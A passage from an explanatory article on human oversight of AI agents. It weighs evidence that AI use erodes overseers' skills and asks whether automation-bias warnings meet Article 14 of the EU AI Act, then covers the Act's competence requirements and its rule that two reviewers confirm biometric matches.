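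Their paper argues for these measures but doesn't test them. The evidence that using AI wears down the skills needed for oversight comes largely from self-reports, research on older kinds of automation and early studies of other tasks, such as essay writing. It doesn't include the same overseers' catch rates over months of work with agents. Users might also adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions. This difference is real, but it doesn't establish how quickly skills decline or whether breaks and rotation would prevent the decline.

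### Would a warning satisfy the EU AI Act?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

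The article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider that displays a sentence warning people not to trust the system too much might seem to satisfy the clause on awareness of automation bias, read by itself, without serving that aim, because people can be aware of a bias and still make as many mistakes. Neither the text about ChatGPT's failings nor the calls for scepticism described earlier clearly helped people, and even the well-timed, specific warnings in the chatbot experiment only partly worked.

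A general warning alone is therefore unlikely to achieve Article 14's purpose, whatever a court might decide about compliance. A provider could make a stronger case by showing that overseers catch more seeded errors without rejecting many more correct outputs, and by reporting the results for different groups of users. In an article by Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca says that frameworks such as the AI Act implicitly assume that adding a person will reduce an algorithm's errors. Banks objects that Article 14 concentrates on the relationship between one system and its designated human, and neglects the colleagues, developers and affected people around them.

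Other parts of the Act require more than awareness. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is a reason to test reviewers before choosing them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Requiring two confirmations lets either reviewer reject a match, so it should catch more false matches, though it will help much less if both reviewers find the same false matches convincing.
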